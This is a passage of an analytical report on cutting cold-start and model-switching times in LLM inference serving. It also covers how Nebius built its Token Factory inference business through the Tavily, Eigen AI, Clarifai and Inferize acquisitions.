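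models in use = *M* × (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

At Alibaba's average of 0.037 requests per second per model and 16.79 seconds per answer, about 46 of 100 models are in use at any moment, even though they receive fewer than four requests per second in total. An operator who lets every answer finish before switching models therefore needs almost one GPU for every two models.

Aegaeon switches models in the middle of answers. This works because a GPU can generate text faster than the provider has promised to deliver it. Suppose three models share a GPU, each needs 25 milliseconds per token, and the provider has promised customers a token every 100 milliseconds. The GPU runs each model for three seconds, producing 120 tokens for each conversation, and spends another three seconds in total on switching. The round takes 12 seconds, which is also how long it takes to deliver 120 tokens at the promised rate.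 The software releases the tokens evenly, so customers don't notice the pause.

Switching has to be fast for this to work. Setting up vLLM for a 13-billion-parameter model could take 26.9 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 4.6. Aegaeon sets up the engine once and reuses it for every model, replacing only the weights and the KV cache. It manages GPU memory itself, so it does not have to stop to clear fragments left by the previous model. If there is room, it also loads the next model while the current one is running. In tests, about half the switches were almost instant and the rest took less than a second.

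Xiang and colleagues tested this on 16 H800 GPUs, using six to process questions and ten to generate answers. At one request per model every ten seconds, the system served 70 models, twice as many as ServerlessLLM. The paper's figure of seven models per GPU counts only the ten GPUs that generated answers, and the average across all 16 is 4.4.

Aegaeon's advantage also depended on users tolerating slow responses. The standard target was a first token within ten seconds and another every 100 milliseconds. When those limits were cut to a fifth, or two seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon did no better than a system that kept two models in each GPU's memory. The retailer's chatbot, with its two-second target for the first words, would be close to that limit.

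Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models for customers. The number of H20 GPUs fell 82%, from 1,192 to 213, and utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%. Xiang and colleagues monitored the system for 70 hours and saw no missed service-level targets. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that its marketplace uses the core technology.

Fast switching may account for less of the saving than it appears to. Twenty-eight of the models ran on one GPU each and 19 ran on four, so one dedicated replica of every model would have needed 104 GPUs. The original fleet had more than 11 times that many, and the new one still has twice that many. Most of the GPUs removed must therefore have been running additional replicas, probably for bursts and failures. Sharing reduces the need for extra replicas, but an operator that started with fewer would save less.

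Two weeks after the Aegaeon paper appeared at a conference, vLLM (2025) published tests of its sleep mode, a simpler option. A sleeping engine frees most of its GPU memory but keeps its process, compiled code and CUDA graphs. Level 1 moves the weights to main memory, while level 2 discards them and reads them from disk again when the engine wakes. Both levels discard the KV cache.

The tests alternated between two small models on an A100. A full restart of Phi-3-vision took 58.1 seconds, while waking it took 2.58 seconds from level 2 and 0.82 seconds from level 1. Since level 2 also reads the weights from disk, engine set-up must have taken up most of the restart. It would take up a smaller share for the largest models, whose weights take much longer to read. According to vLLM, large models take 3 to 6 seconds to wake from level 1, which needs enough main memory to hold all their weights.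 Sleep mode does not speed up the first start, because the engine must have run on a server before it can sleep there.

Another approach is to load weights before they are needed. *WarmServe* (2025) forecasts demand from daily patterns and preloads the weights of several models onto one GPU. It can use memory reserved for running models' KV caches but not yet in use. The longest waits for a first token were up to 50.8 times shorter than with a leading autoscaling system. Its forecasts would miss an unexpected job from a large customer.

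Switching models takes time even at the full speed of the hardware. *JointServe* (2026) calculates that copying a seven-billion-parameter model to a GPU at 24 gigabytes per second takes 0.63 seconds, during which the GPU produces nothing. An ordinary reload took 67.76 seconds. Software that calls several specialised models in turn would wait 0.63 seconds at every switch, and the wait grows in proportion to the size of the model.

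### New weights during reinforcement learning

GPUs can also sit idle when a running model's weights change, which happens repeatedly in reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. Developers often run the attempts on separate inference GPUs, so every replica there needs new weights after each round.

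If 128 inference GPUs wait 100 seconds for each update, they lose about 3,600 GPU-hours over 1,000 rounds, worth about $7,100 at $2 an hour. The replicas don't need a full cold start, because their engines are already set up and only the weights have to change. The new weights are already in the training GPUs' memory, so the task is to move them to the inference GPUs.

Older systems wrote the weights to shared storage and had the replicas read them back. *Laminar* (2025) reports that converting a 4-gigabyte piece of a 32-billion-parameter model into a file took about 8 seconds, and moving it to or from storage took another 10 to 20 seconds. Laminar instead sends the weights over a fast network to relay programs in the inference servers' main memory. The relays hold the new version, so training and generation do not have to pause at the same time.

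*RLBoost* (2025) has each replica fetch the weights itself. The training servers copy the weights to main memory and immediately resume training. Each replica resumes as soon as its own transfer ends, so one with a slow connection no longer delays the others. This matters because RLBoost runs attempts on cheap rented GPUs that the cloud provider can take back at any time, so new replicas keep joining.

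The fastest published update comes from *fabric-lib* (2025), which transferred weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, for models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Existing software took tens to hundreds of seconds. At the start, a control program works out which training GPU sends which weights to which inference GPU, and in what order. After each round, the training GPUs write directly into the inference GPUs' memory, using all the network connections at once. Older methods required all the GPUs to join one coordinated exchange. At 1.3 seconds per update, the 1,000 rounds in the example would waste 46 GPU-hours instead of 3,600.

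Such transfers take up some memory on the receiving side. *WeightBridge* (2026) sends the weights in several rounds through a fixed-size buffer, which by default is 4 gibibytes (about 4.3 gigabytes) per inference worker. A larger buffer means fewer rounds and less waiting between them, but leaves less memory for other uses. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, the transfer time levelled off slightly above the ideal as the buffer grew.

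Some developers train a model and generate its attempts on the same GPUs, which may not have enough memory for both at once. For this case, vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation describes putting the engine into level 2 sleep to free its memory for training. The engine then allocates memory for the weights alone, loads the new weights, and allocates the KV cache last. If it allocated everything at once, it could run out of memory during the update.

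### Restoring an engine that is already set up

Sleep mode keeps an initialized engine's process running on one server. A snapshot saves the engine to disk so it can be restored later without importing libraries, compiling code or recording CUDA graphs again. CRIU has long been able to save ordinary Linux programs, but much of an inference engine's state is in GPU memory, which the operating system does not manage.

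Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *PARALLELGPUOS*, built a system, since renamed PhoenixOS, that saves a GPU program while it keeps running. Because the program may change data during the copy, PhoenixOS predicts which areas of GPU memory each operation will read or change, checks the prediction and uses it to keep the copy consistent. Huang and colleagues list faster cold starts among its uses, along with recovering from failures and moving programs between GPUs.

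NVIDIA added snapshots to its driver, but in April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that the driver could not save memory shared between processes, so it could not directly save a model spread over several GPUs, as the largest models are. Other systems log the instructions a program sends to the GPU and repeat them during the restore, but they could not directly restore CUDA graphs. Liu and colleagues' system, Foundry, saves the graphs separately, so a new replica does not have to record them again.

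A snapshot can also be too big to help. Restoring it takes roughly its size divided by the bandwidth, according to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026). (Dynamo is NVIDIA's software for running inference across many servers.) An engine reserves nearly all of its GPU's memory in advance, so a full snapshot is nearly as large as that memory. For a 141-gigabyte GPU, reading the snapshot from a disk at 7 gigabytes per second would take about 20 seconds.

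Dynamo therefore removes most of the data before saving. The engine first finishes its set-up and warms up without accepting requests. Dynamo then releases the empty KV cache but keeps its addresses reserved, because the CUDA graphs refer to them. A separate process takes over the weights. Dynamo stops the GPU work, copies the remaining GPU data to main memory and saves the process. To restore the engine, it reverses these steps. If 5 gigabytes remained, reading them would take 0.7 seconds. A new server would still have to get the weights from another source.

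If a replica fails while answering, a snapshot made before its first request will not contain the conversations it was handling. *Concordia* (Gan and Gao, 2026), a method for recovering from failures rather than adding replicas, keeps a small program running on the GPU to find and save only the parts of the KV cache that have changed. A two-GPU prototype restored service in about 1.5 seconds without reloading the model.

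Snowflake's *Semi-Persistence* (2026) combines snapshots with weights kept in main memory. Snowflake, a data-management company, published the method and its code on 27 August 2026, five weeks before Nebius announced that it had bought Inferize. The software saves a "skeleton", Snowflake's term for the engine's state and the model's structure without its weights. A skeleton is typically a few gigabytes, and models that differ only in their weights can share one. The weights stay in main memory permanently, so the software can delete the GPU copy when a model goes idle.

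Each GPU's link to main memory has limited bandwidth, so the software also speeds up restoring the weights by sending different parts through several neighbouring GPUs at once. It then gathers them on the target GPU over NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs in the same server. For a model that needs one GPU, this gave 3.7 times the throughput of the best arrangement without NVLink.

Snowflake measured the time to put a model to sleep and wake it again on a server with eight H200 GPUs. Compared with level 2 of vLLM's sleep mode, which reads the weights from disk, the time fell from 1.2–13.5 seconds to 0.2–0.8 seconds for models on one GPU, and from 10.5–40.6 seconds to 1.75–7 seconds for larger models. Level 1 would have been a harder test of waking speed, since vLLM's own figure for waking large models at that level is 3–6 seconds, though on different hardware.

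On eight B300 GPUs, vLLM needed 13.3 to 15.5 minutes to start two of the largest models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2, from a local cache, while Semi-Persistence restored them in 32.8 seconds. For Kimi K2.6, the time fell from 6.3 minutes to about 33 seconds. With restores this fast, an operator could keep far fewer spare replicas for a steady rise in demand, provided that free servers already had the weights in memory. Models of this size take up much of that memory, so a server with 2 terabytes of main memory can hold at most two 1,000-gigabyte sets of weights.

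Moving a model to other GPUs is harder than resuming it on the same ones. When a model runs on several GPUs, Snowflake's software has to rebuild the connections between them. This makes the old CUDA graphs unusable, so the engine must record them again. Saving and restoring the engine's GPU state through NVIDIA's driver takes most of the remaining time.

*ModelLess* (2026), from November, pauses a model in the middle of its answers. It stops accepting requests, saves the KV cache of the conversations in progress to main memory, and then moves out the weights and CUDA graphs. To resume, it restores everything in reverse order and recomputes the last small part of each conversation's cache. In a test with Qwen3-30B, a paused answer continued with the same tokens it would have had without the pause. If any step fails, the replica accepts no requests until the operator restores or rebuilds it.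 An engine that doesn't support pausing must finish its answers before it can sleep.

By late 2026, published systems could wake or switch a prepared model in seconds or less, but starting a model for the first time still took much longer. The speedups below were measured against different baselines, so they cannot be ranked directly or multiplied together. None includes the wait for a newly rented server.

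| Method | Stage shortened | Measured gain | Cost in memory or network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster files and local copies (Fu and colleagues) | Reading weights from disk | 3.6 to 8.2 times as fast as standard loaders | Disk space and main memory on each server |
| Copying between GPUs (Yu and colleagues) | Getting weights to new replicas | 13-billion-parameter model on eight servers in under 1 second | Capacity on the network between GPUs |
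| Splitting the download (*HydraServe*) | Downloading from remote storage | Cold starts up to 4.7 times as fast | Free GPU memory on several servers, and traffic between them |
| Sleep mode, level 1 (vLLM) | Weights and engine set-up | 58.1 seconds to 0.82 for a small model | Main memory for all the weights |
| Switching during answers (Xiang and colleagues) | Engine set-up and weights | Up to 26.9 seconds of set-up to under 1 second for a switch, at 13 billion parameters | Main memory for waiting models and KV caches |
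| Snapshot plus weights in memory (Snowflake) | Engine set-up and weights | 13 to 15 minutes to 33 seconds for the largest models | Main memory for all the weights, and disk space for the skeleton |
| Direct transfer after training (*fabric-lib*) | Replacing weights | Tens or hundreds of seconds to 1.3 seconds | All network connections of both groups of GPUs during the transfer |

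## 2024 to September 2026: Nebius builds and buys an inference business

Nebius had little use for fast starts in its early days, when 98% or 99% of its capacity went to training, as its chief technology officer, Danila Shtan, estimated in a 2026 interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley. A training job can hold the same GPUs for weeks, so a ten-minute start hardly matters. Over the next two years Nebius moved into inference, first with its own service and then by paying for outside teams.

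### A cloud company left over from Yandex

Nebius is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian internet group Yandex, after the parent sold its Russian businesses. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex N.V.'s shares on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Interfax (2024), the founder, Arkady Volozh, resigned from his posts in 2022 when the European Union imposed sanctions on him. The EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024.

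By then the company had agreed to sell its Russian operations to a group of Russian buyers at a valuation of about $5.4 billion. Cyprus Mail's *Yandex NV renamed Nebius Group after Russia split* (2024) describes the price as heavily discounted and the sale as the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion. The last part of the sale closed in July 2024. Nebius's *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* says the company received $2.8 billion in cash and the rest in its own shares, and had 1,300 staff remaining.

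On 16 July Nebius (2024) said that the new group, led by Volozh, had more than a thousand engineers and would become a leader in European AI infrastructure. Its shareholders approved the new name in August, and Nasdaq resumed trading in its shares in October. The group also kept about 28% of the database company ClickHouse and three smaller businesses in data labelling, technology courses and self-driving cars, according to bne IntelliNews's *Nebius aims to become a leading AI infrastructure provider*.

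Nebius's core business was renting out GPUs. Its cloud revenue grew almost 60% in the second quarter of 2024, which the company attributed to selling more GPU capacity.

### AI Studio becomes Token Factory

By late November 2024 Nebius had opened AI Studio, where developers paid by the token to use open models such as Llama 3.1 (Nebius, 2024). On 5 November 2025 it replaced AI Studio with Token Factory and moved existing users across automatically. Bloomberg's *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025) called the launch part of a bid for a broader piece of the AI boom. Co-founder Roman Chernin gives a more defensive reason in The Next Web's *Nebius paid $643 million for 20 people*, saying that Nebius does not want to supply the infrastructure while another company deals with "the real customers".

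Inference was growing inside Nebius's data centres too. Shtan said it once took up almost half of their capacity, though the share rises and falls as customers come and go. He was describing a high point, so his figure is compatible with LeMagIT's report that customers had come to Nebius mainly for training. The figure also presumably includes customers who rent GPUs to run their own models, so Token Factory's share would be smaller.

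Token Factory customers can buy inference in two ways. One is through shared endpoints, which Nebius calls serverless, where customers send requests to models Nebius already has running and pay per token. The January 2026 version of Nebius's *Token Factory pricing* lists two speeds for some models. With Llama 3.3 70B, a thousand requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would cost $1.44 at the base speed and $2.75 at the fast speed. The fast tier probably costs more because it runs requests in smaller batches, which answers each user sooner but produces fewer tokens per GPU. Customers who can wait pay half the base price for batch jobs, which a provider can run on GPUs that would otherwise be idle at night.

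Newer and larger models cost far more. In July 2026, the reseller LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3* page listed Nebius's price for the model as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same thousand requests would cost $39.

On a dedicated endpoint, the customer chooses the region, the GPU type, the number of GPUs per replica, and the minimum and maximum number of replicas. In Nebius's example, a team runs a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s per replica, with two to eight replicas. Nebius's *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour without a commitment. At that rate, the endpoint would cost $18 an hour at its minimum and $72 at its maximum, though Token Factory may charge a different rate. To spend $18 an hour on the shared version of Llama 3.3 70B at January's base price, a customer would have to send 12,500 of those requests an hour, or about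 3.5 a second around the clock. Customers with less traffic need another reason to pay for a dedicated endpoint, such as steadier response times or a model of their own.

Shtan estimates that customers have adjusted the model at least slightly in about 95% of Nebius's inference cases. Token Factory lets them do this through fine-tuning, which trains an open model further on a customer's data to adapt it to a particular job. It also offers distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Nebius says the two can cut inference costs and delays by up to 70%. As of May 2026, however, Nebius's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* still described deploying custom weights on dedicated endpoints as a beta feature that customers had to request.

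Custom models make sharing harder because two retailers that have each changed all of Llama's weights need separate replicas. The provider must then keep more models ready, each with less traffic.

### Who pays while a replica starts

Under Nebius's *Billing Policy*, customers with dedicated endpoints pay nothing while Nebius prepares capacity or restarts a replica, and charges begin when the endpoint is ready. The launch announcement left this open. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute start on eight H100s therefore costs Nebius $6 in rent it cannot collect. Customers still pay for spare replicas, which cost more than the slow starts.

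The policy is less clear about an endpoint that has some replicas running while others are still starting. Under one rule, charges begin as soon as one replica is running, but a table in the same document lists a "partially ready" endpoint as free. Contracts can also change the terms.

A second reason for customers to keep spare replicas is that GPUs may not be available when they need more. Nebius's *Capacity, availability, and service guarantees* guarantees the minimum number of replicas only while the endpoint is active. Replicas above the minimum depend on whether GPUs are free. If the retailer set its minimum to one replica at night, other customers might have taken the GPUs for the other seven by midday. Stopping the endpoint releases all its GPUs, and restarting it can take much longer than the first deployment when demand is high. A faster start would not help a customer who is waiting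 for GPUs. Nebius sells reservations for such cases.

Nebius announced dedicated endpoints with a 99.9% uptime guarantee, but self-service customers have no formal guarantee unless their contract includes one. Instead, Nebius reports that about 99.9% of requests have succeeded in an average month.

Nebius's claim in the launch announcement that Token Factory could handle workloads of more than "hundreds of millions of requests per minute" is hard to believe, and it may have meant tokens. Prosus, the large customer Nebius presented at the launch, used up to 200 billion tokens a day, or 139 million a minute. Even 200 million requests a minute would exceed that number of tokens.

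### What SemiAnalysis found about start-up times

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, tests and rates GPU clouds. *Nebius*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, gave the company a Gold rating and called it an excellent choice for inference with autoscaling. It reported that in some examples of autoscaling, new machines started in around two or three minutes, down from over 10.

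Nanos and colleagues use "startup" to mean downloading a container image or a model file, which is less than a complete cold start. In the formula for start time, this covers the image and the movement of weights, but not the engine's compilation or its recording of CUDA graphs. They credit the improvement to Nebius's storage system. They do not name the model or give its size, or make clear whether they or Nebius took the measurements.

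If the file was a 70-billion-parameter model of 140 gigabytes, two to three minutes would mean a speed of 0.8 to 1.2 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes would take 14 to 21 minutes. Nebius's storage can deliver much more in total, since Shtan describes one customer reading about a terabyte per second from it. But that customer was making almost 100,000 requests per second to supply a whole training cluster. A single new server would get only a small part of that throughput.

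Nebius's servers run customers' programs inside virtual machines, simulated computers that software can create and remove quickly. Some customers worry that this slows the GPUs down. Nebius says it does not, and Nanos and colleagues found performance consistent with that claim in initial tests. They also praised Nebius's preemptible machines, which customers rent cheaply on the condition that Nebius can take them back. Nebius lists preemptible H100s from $0.79 an hour, about a sixth of the standard price. Nebius can therefore earn money from GPUs it holds in reserve, provided it can reclaim them and start a model on them in time.

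In their review, Nanos and colleagues were more critical of Nebius on reliability, accusing it of cherry-picking when it advertised a 3,000-GPU cluster that ran for 56.6 hours without a failure. They considered Nebius's example of a hypothetical cluster with one failure every 26,446 GPU-hours more realistic. At that rate, an operator running 100 replicas on eight GPUs each would see a failure about every 33 hours. Any failure that takes a replica down leads to another start, even if demand has not changed.

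SemiAnalysis was not entirely independent of Nebius. Patel, one of the three authors, supplied a quotation for the Token Factory announcement, praising the low cost of Nebius's custom-built servers and saying he was excited about the new platform.

### Tavily: search for AI agents

On 10 February 2026, Nebius announced its first purchase of the year, Tavily, a company that began in 2024 and sells web search for AI agents. Tavily gives an agent relevant passages of text that its model can read directly, with their sources, rather than the list of links a person gets from a web search.

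Nebius (2026) did not disclose the price it paid for Tavily. Globes's *Nebius buys Israeli agentic search co Tavily* cites a Bloomberg report of $275 million, and SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure giant Nebius buys agentic search startup Tavily* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Calcalist for a total of up to $400 million if Tavily meets certain targets. Both articles describe Tavily as Israeli, although its lawyers, Hogan Lovells (2026), say its headquarters are in New York. The investment research firm Sacra calculates that $275 million was about 98 times Tavily's 2025 revenue, which implies revenue of about $2.8 million.

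Nebius was evidently not paying for Tavily's current sales. Chernin said developers would no longer have to assemble an agent from several companies' products, because Nebius could sell them both the computing to run a model and the search. More than a million developers also used Tavily's product, and they could become inference customers. Tavily's founder, Rotem Weiss, joined Nebius with the team and continued to run the product under the Tavily name.

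The purchase gave Nebius something new to sell alongside Token Factory, but it did not make models run faster or start sooner. The next two deals focused on inference.

### Eigen AI: smaller weights and faster calculations

On 1 May 2026, Nebius agreed to buy Eigen AI, a Californian startup that makes open models run more efficiently, for about $643 million (Nebius, 2026). Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026) reports that Nebius would pay about $98 million in cash and 3.8 million of its shares, and that Eigen AI had 20 employees. The shares made up 85% of the price, at an average of about $143 each.

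Eigen AI's best-known technique is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. The software divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If the weights in one group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, 16 levels spaced 0.1 apart cover the range. The software then rounds a weight of 0.234 to 0.2 and stores it as level 10, counting from zero. It also stores the group's scale so that the GPU can turn level 10 back into 0.2.

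When the model runs, it multiplies each weight by a number that depends on the text, called an activation. Rounding errors do more harm in weights that are usually multiplied by large activations. Wei-Chen Wang, a co-founder of Eigen AI, worked on activation-aware weight quantisation (AWQ), which won a best paper award at the MLSys conference in 2024. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the most important weights. It enlarges them before rounding, so that the error is smaller in proportion, and scales down the matching activations to compensate.

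For a model with 70 billion parameters, the saving works out as follows:

| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Scales (one per 128 weights) | none | about 1 GB |
| H100 GPUs needed, at 80 GB each | 2 | 1 |
| Memory left for conversations | 20 GB | 44 GB |

With Llama 3.3 70B, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2.6 gigabytes of KV cache at 16 bits. Ignoring the engine's own memory use, two GPUs can hold the unquantised model and seven such conversations, while one GPU can hold the quantised model and 16. The Next Web describes a similar saving, from four GPUs to two. Quantisation also speeds up loading. At one gigabyte per second, the 36-gigabyte quantised model loads in 36 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the 140-gigabyte original.

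The GPU needs software designed to use the smaller weights. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026) explains that Eigen AI also replaces some of a model's kernels, the small programs that carry out its calculations on the GPU. Suppose one kernel expanded the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and wrote them to memory, and a second kernel read them to do the multiplication. The GPU would read 36 gigabytes, write 140 and read those 140 back, a total of 316, which is more than twice the traffic of the uncompressed model. A single custom kernel can read the 36 gigabytes, expand each piece inside the processor and multiply it immediately.

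Eigen AI's software also uses LoRA to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a typical LoRA add-on has about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% of the original 67 million. An inference engine can attach several customers' add-ons to one running model, so these customers can share a replica, while customers who retrain the whole model still need their own.

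How much Nebius can save depends on the models its customers choose. Kimi K2.6 already uses only 4 bits per weight, so AWQ can do little to shrink it further. Nebius argues that open models are usually released unoptimised and that newer designs bring new problems with memory and data routing. If so, the purchase is valuable more for what the team can do with the next model than for a technique it published in 2024.

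### The price of 20 people

The Next Web calculates that Nebius paid roughly $32 million per employee, a sum it says "requires explanation". Chernin explains it by saying that providers compete over "who can extract more tokens for the same price". He compared the Eigen AI team to Olympic runners in that competition.

The $643 million price of Eigen AI would buy about 21,000 advanced chips at Deloitte's figure of $30,000 each, before the cost of servers and buildings. If Eigen AI's work increased the output of each GPU by 50%, an assumed figure, Nebius would have to apply it to about 43,000 GPUs to match the output of 21,000 new ones. That is more than the roughly 30,000 GPUs in Alibaba's model marketplace when Xiang and colleagues studied it. The purchase looks better if Nebius expects Token Factory to grow to about 43,000 GPUs, or if it cannot get more chips and power at any price. Chernin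 gave scarce capacity as a reason for the deal.

Before the purchase, Nebius and Eigen AI had jointly optimised several models, and their versions ranked among the fastest in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services. Nebius therefore already had some of the benefit as a partner. Buying the startup gave it a research office in the San Francisco Bay Area and control over the team's future work.

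### Clarifai: deciding where models run

Eleven days after the Eigen AI announcement, Nebius hired the core engineering and research team of Clarifai, an American AI company, without buying the company. It also bought Clarifai's patents on inference and related technology and took a permanent licence to its current inference software, which Clarifai can still offer to others (Nebius, 2026). The licence excludes Clarifai's older image-recognition models and its work for the US government and military. Nebius did not disclose what it paid. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai's compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) calls the deal an "acqui-hire", meaning one made mainly to recruit a team.

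The licensed software includes compute orchestration, which manages models across many machines, even when they belong to different owners. A hospital, for example, might have a few GPUs in its own building and rent others from two clouds. When it needs another replica of a model, the software would go through these steps:

1. It checks which machines have enough free GPU memory for the model.
2. It rules out any that break the hospital's rules, such as rented machines if the model handles patient records.
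3. It picks the cheapest or fastest of the remaining machines and starts the replica there.
4. It sends requests to the replica once it is ready, and moves them elsewhere if it fails.

This could also help Nebius sell Token Factory to organisations that cannot send their data to an outside cloud. Shtan says Nebius designed the service from the start so it could run outside its own data centres. Nebius would then earn money from software even when a customer supplied the GPUs.

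Matthew Zeiler, Clarifai's founder, became head of research at Nebius, where his work includes agents, long-term memory and token efficiency. Other Clarifai engineers joined the infrastructure teams.

### Why buy instead of build

Shtan called the acquisitions "a shortcut". He said that Nebius could have developed the expertise itself, but that Eigen AI provided it "today, not in half a year". He added that most techniques for running models efficiently are public, but that no one has collected them in one place and applying them takes daily research. The same model can need ten times as many GPUs for one kind of work as for another, even with similar numbers of tokens. On this view, Nebius was paying for engineers who could find the right settings for each customer.

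Nebius may not earn the money back. The Next Web notes that providers' prices are easy to compare and that customers can switch at little cost. Nebius advertises that customers can move to Token Factory easily because it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, but this also makes it easy for them to leave for another provider that uses the format. If competitors achieve similar savings, much of the benefit will go to customers through lower prices.

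Nebius says customers want more than cheap tokens. In its post on the software layer, it argues that most providers concentrate on one or two parts of inference, whereas it designs all the parts to work together. Shtan was more tentative in his interview. He said the market was too young to know what would matter most, so Nebius was placing bets everywhere and would put more money into the ones that succeeded.

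The strategy also means reserving some GPU capacity for Token Factory that Nebius could otherwise sell in multi-year contracts like those it has with Microsoft and Meta, according to The Next Web. In return, Nebius charges higher prices for inference at short notice. A long contract brings in money whether or not the customer uses the GPUs, but Nebius has to find customers for the capacity it reserves. The longer its models take to start, the more of that capacity it must keep ready.

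### The part that was still slow

Nebius divides inference into three layers. The infrastructure layer includes data centres, networks and storage. Above it, the model and runtime layer makes each model run efficiently, and the system layer directs requests and determines where replicas run. The company assigned Eigen AI to the model and runtime layer and Clarifai to the system layer.

| Source of the technology | Main contribution | Effect on a cold start |
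|---|---|---|
| Nebius's own storage | Delivers software and weights to servers | Shorter downloads |
| Eigen AI | Smaller weights and faster kernels | Less data to load, but the engine must still set itself up |
| Clarifai | Places replicas and directs requests | Can find a free machine sooner, but not load the model faster |
| Tavily | Web search for agents | None |

Nebius did not mention start-up time when it described these layers in May, so it may not have regarded slow starts as a gap. But none of the three deals directly addressed engine set-up, which Liu and colleagues found could take more than ten minutes for a large model. Custom kernels can make set-up longer if the engine has to compile them on each new server.

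Better efficiency reduces the need for spare capacity. In the earlier example of steadily rising demand, a ten-minute start required 20 spare replicas. If Eigen AI's methods doubled what each replica could handle, ten would be enough, still far more than the one needed with a 30-second start.

Agents make a new replica's first minutes even slower. Shtan says that with long-running agents, the KV cache can already hold results for 98% of the text a model needs to process, so the GPUs process only 1,000 tokens of a 50,000-token request. A replica that has just started has an empty cache and must process all 50,000, unless the software can copy the stored results from another machine. Without that copying, even a replica that started instantly would be slower than established ones until its cache filled.

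## 2018 to October 2026: Inferize, from its founders' earlier company to its sale

Before starting Inferize, its founders were executives at Granulate, according to CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Granulate's software let companies do the same computing with fewer ordinary processors.

### Granulate: fewer servers for the same work

Asaf Ezra and Tal Saiag founded Granulate in 2018. Its product was an agent, a small program that runs in the background on a server. According to TLV Partners' *Portfolio*, the agent monitored the load on cloud servers and adjusted them as they ran to improve performance. TLV Partners is an Israeli venture capital fund that invested in Granulate's seed round.

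Software of this kind can save money because an operating system divides a server's processor time by general rules, which have to work for every program and so are rarely the best for any particular one. Suppose a shop's website runs on a server where hundreds of tasks answer customers and a few others write records to disk. The operating system may interrupt a task halfway through a customer's request to run a record-writing task. When the first task resumes, some of its data may no longer be in the processor's small, fast cache, and the processor has to wait to fetch it again from main memory. An agent that has monitored the server for a while could let the request finish first. If many such adjustments cut the processor time per request by a fifth, 80 servers could do the work of 100.

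Intel bought Granulate in 2022 for a reported price of about $650 million. The purchase made sense for a maker of server processors, since customers get more from a chip when the software on it runs more efficiently.

Guy Bortnikov, Inferize's chief executive, was probably not a co-founder of Granulate, although 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)收购以色列初创公司Inferize加码AI推理业务 交易金额最高或达1.5亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, calls him one. The article is also imprecise in listing Clarifai among the companies Nebius bought. CTech's "former Granulate executives" is the safer description.

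Kabakibo and colleagues found that most of vLLM's set-up is work for the CPU, so experience with ordinary processors is useful for starting AI models. An engineer who has spent years on how an operating system handles processes, memory and files would know where to look for the time lost in set-up. Recording CUDA graphs, however, requires knowledge of Nvidia's software.

Noam Salinger, another former Granulate executive, runs Impala AI, an Israeli startup in the same business that helps companies run large language models more cheaply. Its seed round, led by the funds Viola Ventures and NFX, raised $11 million, according to Ynetnews' *Impala AI emerges from stealth with $11 million seed round*.

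### Ten months as an independent company

Bortnikov founded Inferize with Lior Gorbonos, its chief technology officer, in late 2025 or early 2026. Globes reported on 1 October that the company was ten months old, which would put its founding in early December. Telecompaper's *Nebius acquires Israeli start-up Inferize* dates its founding to January. The founders may have begun work in December and registered the company the next month, but this is a guess.

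According to CTech, Inferize raised $10 million less than nine months before the sale, so in January 2026 at the earliest. It never announced the round. Globes names TLV Partners as the only investor, so the fund presumably supplied the whole amount. TLV managing partner Shahar Tzafrir told Globes that the founders chose the fund because they knew it from its investment in Granulate.

The company then worked without publicity. Nebius says Inferize had a working prototype within three months of its inception, which would be March or April. By October it had 17 employees in a Tel Aviv office but had not launched a product commercially, so outsiders had no sales record by which to judge the technology.

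Inferize probably did not sell because it was short of money. Assuming each employee cost $250,000 a year, 17 would have cost $4.25 million a year. Renting eight-GPU servers around the clock at Nebius's list price of $4.50 per GPU-hour would have added about $315,000 a year per server, or $3.2 million for ten. With ten servers, $10 million would have lasted about 16 months, and the company did not start with all 17 employees.

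A more likely reason to sell early is that software that starts models has to work closely with a provider's storage, its inference engine and the system that assigns GPUs. An independent Inferize would have had to persuade one provider after another to let it change those parts, and then keep up with each provider's updates. Bortnikov hinted at this when he said that at Nebius the technology "can go straight into the platform".

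### What the technology is supposed to do

The boldest public claim about Inferize comes from its investor TLV Partners, which says the company brings large models online "in seconds, not tens of minutes". TLV Partners gives no model, GPU or measured time with the claim, so it could describe several quite different achievements.

Inferize's speed advantage depends on the starting point, which is uncertain. If Inferize can start a very large model in 30 seconds, that is 54 times as fast as H Company's slowest start, which took 27 minutes, but only ten times as fast as the five minutes that Yuan and colleagues measured with the GPUs and software already in place. Part of the larger gain would come from having a server ready, which any provider can do if it is willing to pay for one.

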